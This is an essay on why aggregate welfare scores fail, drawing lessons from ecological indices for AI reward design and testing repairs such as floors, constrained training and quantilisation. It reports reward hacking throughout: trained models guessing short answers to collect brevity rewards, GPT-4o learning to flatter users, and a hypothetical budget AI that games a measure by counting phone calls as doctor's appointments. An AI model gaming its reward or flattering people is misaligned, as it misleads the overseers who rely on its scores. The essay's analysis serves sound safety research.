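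Costanza's formula for ecosystem health uses only three inputs, while a language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about friendship, fairness and regret. The model may therefore identify a bad trade-off that a formula would score as an improvement. Developers also train today's chatbots on several kinds of feedback rather than building them around a single formula for human welfare.

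The experiments with medical rubrics partly support this objection. The panel of AI judges, working without a rubric, noticed faults that the weighted list had missed, but the model in training still learned to satisfy the list. Similarly, GPT-4o's training data presumably included plenty of text about flattery, yet the model came to flatter people. A broad understanding of human values helps a model only if training doesn't reward it for ignoring what it understands. Proofs about a machine that maximises one fixed score therefore don't describe current chatbots well as a whole, but they do describe one of the forces acting on them.

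Most of the welfare scores proposed for AI are meant for evaluation, and their designers generally warn against treating them as complete. This makes the worst outcomes less likely for now. A developer who uses a score to choose the best of ten finished models is still optimising for it, but only weakly. With so few candidates, even a scorer that makes rare, enormous errors usually does little harm. This protection depends on keeping evaluation separate from training, but some designers, such as Hilliard and colleagues, want their scores to guide both.

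### Can a society be healthy?

Suter's objection that an ecosystem has no normal state of health applies to "societal health" too. Someone who calls a society sick because fewer people marry or go to church is expressing a preference.

But a society consists of people whose lives can go well or badly, and they can say so. If "societal health" is just shorthand for how well those lives are going, it avoids Suter's first objection. The objection applies again when a score counts features of the society as a whole, such as cohesion or stability, as good in themselves. A government could raise a stability score by frightening its critics into silence. Fleurbaey cites a theorem that a score must be based on how individual people are doing, or it will sometimes treat a gain for someone as a loss for society.

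Not everyone would accept that restriction. Thoma mentions egalitarians who care less about who has what than about whether people can deal with each other as equals. Adding up people's separate satisfactions might miss this, because it is a relationship between them.

Suter's complaint about meaningless units applies less to the WELLBY, which is easier to interpret than Costanza's score for a lake. But the WELLBY still assumes that a rise in life satisfaction from 3 to 4 is as large an improvement as a rise from 7 to 8, and researchers disagree about whether people use the scale that way. An overall score for societal health that mixed life satisfaction with crime rates, trust and biodiversity would be no easier to interpret than Costanza's.

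A score based only on living people's satisfaction also leaves out anyone or anything that cannot answer a survey. Frijters and colleagues suggest asking carers about small children and people with severe dementia, but future generations have no carers to ask. Burger and colleagues warn that satisfaction can rise while people destroy the environment their descendants will need. The score can also miss harm to wildlife. In a German study that Frijters and colleagues cite, each extra hectare of abandoned land within a kilometre of home lowered life satisfaction by about 0.04 points. If the same were true in Bristol, building on the derelict but species-rich Temple Island would count as a gain for its neighbours, and the score would not include the loss of habitat.

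### Which lessons carry over

Some of the lessons do not depend on ecology. When goods compete for resources, an AI system that maximises some of them will tend to take resources from the others. An assumed baseline can create a gain on paper, as when a project is credited with saving a wood that nobody was going to fell, or an AI system with improvements in workers' lives that were already under way. Strict rules also produce false alarms, because the more floors a rule has, the more likely it is that some measurement will fall below one by chance. A welfare objective with many floors would therefore sometimes fail a harmless AI system, just as the one-out-all-out rule can fail a healthy river.

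Other lessons depend on facts about fish, fieldwork or land. Trawlers' catch rates stayed high as cod declined because the remaining fish gathered in dense patches that captains knew how to find. There is no general reason to expect a measure of loneliness to behave like that. Zeros distort the Living Planet Index partly because ecologists rarely start counting a species where it is absent. A survey that draws a new random sample of people each year avoids that bias.

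Ohio's success may be harder to transfer than some of the failures. Its biologists could compare a damaged stream with the least damaged ones in the same region. People would not agree so easily on which societies are least damaged, and their choice would build a view of the good life into the standard. Ecology also offers little guidance on a system that changes what the people it serves say about their own welfare. A developer can mislead the surveyor who scores a meadow, but the score doesn't depend on reports from the species that live there.

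## Which repairs tried in ecology could work for AI?

Ecologists have tried to repair their scores in several ways. Ohio required rivers to pass each of its indices separately, England restricts which habitats can replace which, and the team behind the Living Planet Index recalculates it without extreme values. AI researchers have tried very similar repairs, mostly since 2025. They can also test repairs faster than ecologists can, because a training run takes days or weeks, while a river can take decades to recover.

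### Floors

A floor is a minimum level that a component must meet, however much the others gain. The strictest example in ecology is the European rule that grades a river by its worst element. This rule can cause false alarms and hide progress.

In AI, the nearest equivalent is constrained training. A well-known version, Safe RLHF, uses one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives its objective. Apart from a term that keeps the system close to its starting point, it is:

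maximise average helpfulness, subject to average harm ≤ limit

Because the limit applies to average harm, harmless answers can again compensate for harmful ones. If the limit is 1, a system can meet it with 99 answers that score 0 for harm and one that scores 100. Training may not even keep the average within the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee that the trained model will respect the limit, and proposes a method that guarantees this with a stated probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit. This bounds how far the model can exceed the limit, but harm is still measured by the average.

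*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) still adds the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, but adjusts the harmlessness score first. A shortfall below a threshold counts double, while each further gain above it counts for less. Suppose the threshold is 0. One answer scores 4 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.5 for each. A plain sum gives both answers 1 point, but the adjusted sum gives the first −2 and the second 0.9.

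They trained a small model, Gemma 2B, with each sum. An AI judge found the adjusted version less harmful in 75 per cent of the comparisons that weren't ties, and about equally helpful. Their figures imply that more than half of the comparisons were ties. The method also doesn't set a true floor, since a helpfulness score of 7 would put the harmful answer first again.

Stricter rules can backfire in training. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained language models on mathematics problems with two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for a response under 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). These are the results for one small model, Qwen3-4B:

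| Reward | Problems solved in at least one of four tries | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 310 |
| Sum of the two | 22% | 9 |
| Minimum of the two | 22% | 9 |
| Constrained training | 22% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58% | 175 |

When trained with the sum, the minimum or the constraint, the model stopped working through the problems and guessed. The minimum rewards only answers that are both short and right, so a long correct solution scores no more than a wrong one. Before training, only 0.3 per cent of the model's responses were both short and right, so guessing was probably the easiest way to get any reward. Similarly, a government that repairs seven of a river's eight failing elements doesn't improve the river's grade.

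A floor also depends on accurate measurement, and errors are more dangerous when a machine searches for plans that pass. With the error rates in the earlier river example, a river with one bad element passes about 3 per cent of the time. If a machine tries 75 unacceptable plans, each with an independent 3 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 90 per cent.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a simulated robot arm. The robot generated several candidate movements, and a checking program predicted the result of each. One selection method rejected every movement predicted to break a safety rule, then chose the most useful of the rest. When the researchers added random errors to the program's predictions of where objects would be, the number of decisions in which an unsafe movement got through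 rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.

People can also treat a floor or a ceiling as a target. Manheim's example is a legal limit on airline crews' working hours. Airlines now schedule crews as close to the limit as they can, and the crews may be more overworked than before anyone measured their hours.

### Limits on trades

England's like-for-like rules let developers trade habitat but restrict which kinds can replace which. This limits compensation between habitats without requiring every habitat to reach a fixed standard, but it can't ensure that the replacement is worth anything. Manheim describes a similar problem with emissions credits, which let places that missed their climate targets buy reductions made elsewhere. Carbon was traded only for carbon, yet many of the credits had cost almost nothing to generate and were close to worthless.

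The last row of the table above shows an equivalent rule for AI. Li and colleagues score correctness and brevity as 0 or 1 and combine them like this:

reward = correctness × (1 + brevity) ÷ 2

A wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a short correct answer earns 1. The model trained this way solved nearly as many problems as the one trained on correctness alone and used 44 per cent fewer tokens. The rule also worked for programming. Adding a reward for speed to the reward for working code cut the same model's success rate from 59 to 35 per cent, because it wrote fast programs that were wrong. Rewarding speed only when the code worked left the success rate almost unchanged.

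This is the most encouraging training result for any of the six repairs, but the repair requires one goal that clearly comes first. In mathematics, correctness clearly comes before brevity, but it is much less clear whether health should come before friendship. If health were the condition for all other rewards, a system would get no reward for easing the loneliness of someone whose illness it couldn't treat. Making every component a condition doesn't help either, because with scores of 0 or 1 that rule is the same as the minimum, which failed.

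Li and colleagues choose the main goal automatically. They train briefly on each reward alone and pick the one that changes the model least, on the theory that an easily exploited reward changes it more by teaching it strange shortcuts. They ended up with correctness in every setting they tried. They acknowledge that a small change doesn't prove that a reward matches what people want. It would also be an odd way to decide which human needs take priority, a decision that Ruan's floors leave to public institutions.

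### A profile in place of a score

Reporting components separately can also keep one from hiding another. The largest attempt at this in conservation is the monitoring system for the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted in 2022. The framework has four goals for 2050 and 23 targets for 2030, and countries report on a long list of indicators.

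Even a long list of indicators can leave parts of a goal unmeasured. *Assessing coverage of the monitoring framework of the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework* (Affinito, Butchart and colleagues, 2025) divides the framework's goals and targets into 190 elements that can be measured independently. The required indicators fully cover 19 per cent of these elements and partly cover another 40 per cent. If every country also reported all the optional indicators and breakdowns, full coverage would rise to 29 per cent and partial coverage to 47 per cent, but 12 per cent of the elements would still have no indicator. No element of the goal on sharing the benefits of genetic resources fairly is even partly covered.

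These figures depend on countries being able to supply the data. According to a 2026 draft text from the CBD's own forum, many countries had difficulty with the main indicators, which left gaps in the first global report. The problem is old. *Uneven use of biodiversity indicators in 5th National Reports* found that only a fifth of the indicators in an earlier round of reports matched those the CBD had recommended.

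A July 2026 draft of the global report's summary, the CBD Secretariat's *Summary, conclusions and key messages of the global review of collective progress* (2026), gives a profile of four separate measures for each target but also brings back an overall score. Half of the score comes from countries' assessments of their own progress, adjusted for how much of the target their plans cover, and half comes from the indicators. The score gives no weight to how many countries supplied data.

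Target 8, on climate change, scored 0.75, the highest of the first ten targets, while Target 10, on farming, fishing and forestry, scored 0.50. Yet the two targets were within two percentage points of each other on coverage, self-assessment and indicators, and only 18 per cent of countries had reported any figures for Target 8, compared with 57 per cent for Target 10. Anyone who read only the overall scores would think the world was doing much better on climate than on farming.

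Governments' well-being dashboards have a different problem. More than two thirds of OECD governments have such frameworks, but they tend to "sit on the shelf" without changing decisions, according to Katherine Trebeck in the Club of Rome's *Indications of a better world?* (2025). Trebeck attributes this partly to laws and habits built around GDP, officials too busy with crises, and confusion over the number of rival measures. Trebeck would like communities to choose indicators that are easy to understand, such as the number of girls who cycle to school. That number would be easier to remember than a dashboard, but a council could raise it by giving away bicycles without making the roads safer.

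AI developers can publish a profile of separate scores for a finished system, like the flourishing benchmark's, which showed o3's weak score for faith. Keeping the scores separate during training is harder. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) notes that most methods for training on several goals still reduce the rewards to a single number. Giving a model separate figures also doesn't guarantee that it will take each one into account. GPT-4o mini overshot one target by almost 11,000 units even though it was given a list of every penalty.

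### Checks from outside the target

People have less reason to distort a measure that doesn't affect their reward, so comparing a score with such a measure can show that the score is wrong. The Sheffield researchers visited new housing estates and found only about half of the promised ecological features.

In the global biodiversity report, countries judged 36 per cent of their national targets for Target 4, on halting extinctions, to be achieved or on track, while the indicators scored progress at 0 per cent. The gap gives reviewers a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show that the countries were dishonest. They were judging their own national targets, which can be easier than the global one, and extinction indicators respond slowly. The indicators also aren't fully independent of the countries. Affinito and colleagues explain that where international bodies calculate a figure,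 the convention enters it in a country's report, and the country may replace it with its own.

Manheim discusses several ways to make a measure harder to game, all of which have costs:

- A secret measure is hard to exploit, but secrecy wears off as people see who gets rewarded, and it can seem unfair.
- Choosing the measure or its weights afterwards has a similar effect, but it delays feedback and gives the people who choose more room for favouritism.
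- Random weights make gaming less profitable, but they also match the real goal less closely.
- Using several measures helps only if people can't exploit them all in the same way. Tests in more subjects don't help if pupils cheat on every test.

AI developers use versions of most of these repairs. A held-out evaluation, which is a test not used in training, works much like a secret measure. In the experiments with medical rubrics, a separate panel of judges found the marks that a weak judge had wrongly given a model. But a held-out test can share the training rubrics' gaps, as HealthBench did.

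Randomisation has had less success. Li and colleagues tested a method that randomly leaves out some rewards, using separate rewards for correctness, brevity and giving a negative number as the answer. The model still learned to exploit the two easy rewards, and its accuracy fell sharply, probably because leaving a reward out some of the time doesn't make it harder to earn the rest of the time.

Secrecy is also less suitable for public decisions than for product tests. A company can hide its test questions from a model, but a council that refuses someone care may have to explain how it decided.

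### Open weights

If the weights are value judgements, a publisher can show how the results change under different weights. Rickels and colleagues did something similar for the Ocean Health Index when they varied how far high scores could offset low ones. Ruan and colleagues would require an AI system's benefits to hold under other weights. Such tests reveal when a result depends on one arbitrary choice, but they can leave officials with no clear answer.

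Alternatively, researchers can derive the weights from the choices of the people affected. An IMF article describes a 2014 survey by Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Szembrot that covered 136 aspects of well-being. People chose between pairs of imaginary national policies, each better in some respects and worse in others, and the researchers inferred the weights from their choices. Freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power had the highest weight, which the researchers set at 1. Health and financial security had almost three quarters of that weight. Long lives and average income had no more than 54 per cent of it, although life expectancy and income are two of the Human Development Index's three components. Not feeling anxious, which British statisticians measure regularly, had less than a quarter.

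The survey was based on what people value rather than on which statistics already existed. But the choices were hypothetical, and many of the 136 aspects overlap. An average can also hide a minority with very different priorities. The weights measure the value of a little more of each thing at present, so they go out of date as conditions change. In the earlier example of a city that starts with most of its spending on parks, residents would at first value extra health care far more than extra parks, but would value both equally once spending was even. A machine that kept using the first set of weights in a sum would keep cutting parks long after residents wanted it to stop.

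Stated weights may not determine what a model learns. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, 90 per cent of the weight was on correctness and 10 per cent on giving a negative answer. Qwen3-4B remained accurate, but the smaller Qwen3-1.7B gave negative answers almost every time and solved only 4 per cent of the problems. The training method compares several answers to the same question and rescales their rewards by how much they differ. If none of the answers is correct, their rewards differ only by the small bonus for negative answers, and rescaling makes that bonus count as much as a large one.

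Developers could also avoid choosing one set of weights for everybody. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) proposes a small portfolio of models for people who weigh several rewards differently. That may suit personal assistants, but not decisions such as a city's budget, where one choice applies to everyone.

### Less pressure

The repairs so far are all meant to improve the score or the rules around it. Another approach is to stop raising the score before it reaches its maximum. Conservation targets often work this way. The drawback is that once a government meets a target of protecting 17 per cent of its land, the target gives it no further incentive, even if it has protected the wrong land.

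*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) treats some goals as thresholds to meet instead of quantities to maximise. Its system looks for the most helpful answer that is harmless enough. On a scale from −36 to 0, GPT-4 judged more than 90 per cent of the answers scoring −12 or above to be harmless, so the paper suggests a threshold around −12. This seems reasonable, but almost a tenth of the answers that meet the threshold could still be harmful, and choosing the most helpful answer might favour them.

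Quantilisation also reduces the pressure on the main score. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. The designer starts with a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, each with a probability. The machine ranks them by score and picks at random from the top tenth, in proportion to those probabilities.

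If the machine chooses at random from the top tenth of ordinary actions, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was at the start, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of ordinary actions. If one ordinary action in a thousand is disastrous, the machine picks a disaster in at most one decision in a hundred, on average. Choosing from the top hundredth raises the limit on expected harm to a hundred times.

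Picking at random from the top-scoring tenth of answers helps when the scorer makes rare, huge and harmful errors. In the earlier example of such a scorer, picking the highest-scoring of 10,000 answers gave an average quality of −5, while a random pick from the top tenth gives about 1.7. But the random pick does worse when the scorer makes only ordinary errors, averaging about 1.2, compared with 2.7 for the highest-scoring answer.

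MIRI warns that the method depends heavily on the starting range and does badly when decisions repeat. If each decision carries a 1 in 100 risk of disaster, 300 independent decisions give a 95 per cent chance of at least one disaster.

Softer selection has had modest success in experiments. Khattar and colleagues had their robot choose at random among high-scoring movements, favouring the best ones, instead of always taking the top one. When the checker wrongly estimated how strongly the arm would respond, the share of tasks completed safely rose from about 48 per cent to about 52 or 53 per cent. When the predicted positions of objects were wrong, it rose only from 44.5 to 45.8 per cent. No single setting was best for every kind of error.

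Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, for a broad class of selection methods, true quality changes direction at most once as selection pressure increases. Developers can therefore search for the best stopping point without checking for a second peak further on. But the paper's method needs some answers scored on the true goal, and for human welfare those scores might take years to collect.

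Conservationists also use adaptive management, in which they treat a policy as an experiment, monitor the results and change the policy when it does harm. Monitoring alone isn't enough. Canada kept its cod quota high even after scientists had corrected their estimate of the stock. *MONA* (2025), a paper on reward hacking, points out that repairing a reward afterwards works only if developers can find a fix that doesn't break the system and make it before the system does serious damage.

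### One city's budget

Suppose a city uses an AI system to divide its health and social budget. The system scores each possible budget by averaging three measures from 0 to 100: access to a doctor, financial security and social contact. They now stand at 60, 58 and 55, an average of 57.7. After searching an enormous number of budgets, the system recommends one with predicted scores of 85, 62 and 38, an average of 61.7.

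The plan closes day centres for older people, which is a hidden loss. It also pays for an automated phone line, which games a measure because the clinics' software records its calls as doctor's appointments. Finally, it closes a women's refuge, which none of the three measures covers.

| Repair | Loss of social contact | Phone calls counted as appointments | Closed refuge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of 50 under each measure | Caught | Missed | Missed |
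| Limits on trades | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Separate profile | Visible, if anyone acts on it | Missed | Missed |
| Independent checks | Missed, unless auditors question the trade | Caught | Caught only if auditors look beyond the three measures |
| Open weights | Caught under some weights | Missed | Caught only if residents can name what is missing |
| Less pressure | Less likely | Less likely | Depends on the starting range |

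The floor would block this plan, but the system could then propose one that cut social contact to 51. A limit on trades could block the second plan too, for example by requiring the city to replace a closed day centre with something that gives the same people as much company.

With open weights, the result would depend on how much residents value social contact. If financial security keeps a third of the weight, the plan scores higher than the present budget unless social contact's share exceeds about 43 per cent. But that calculation still relies on the false figure for access. If auditors rang patients and found that the true figure was 66, the plan's average would drop to 55.3, below the present budget's even with equal weights and full compensation.

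To reduce the pressure, the city could have the system choose at random from the top tenth of budgets similar to those that past councils had passed. If few councils had replaced day centres with a phone line, the system would seldom do so. But if they had often cut funding for refuges, it might well cut it too. The city could also try the plan in one district for six months and reverse it if people were worse off. It could then reopen the day centres, but it couldn't undo the harm to a woman who had needed the refuge during the trial.
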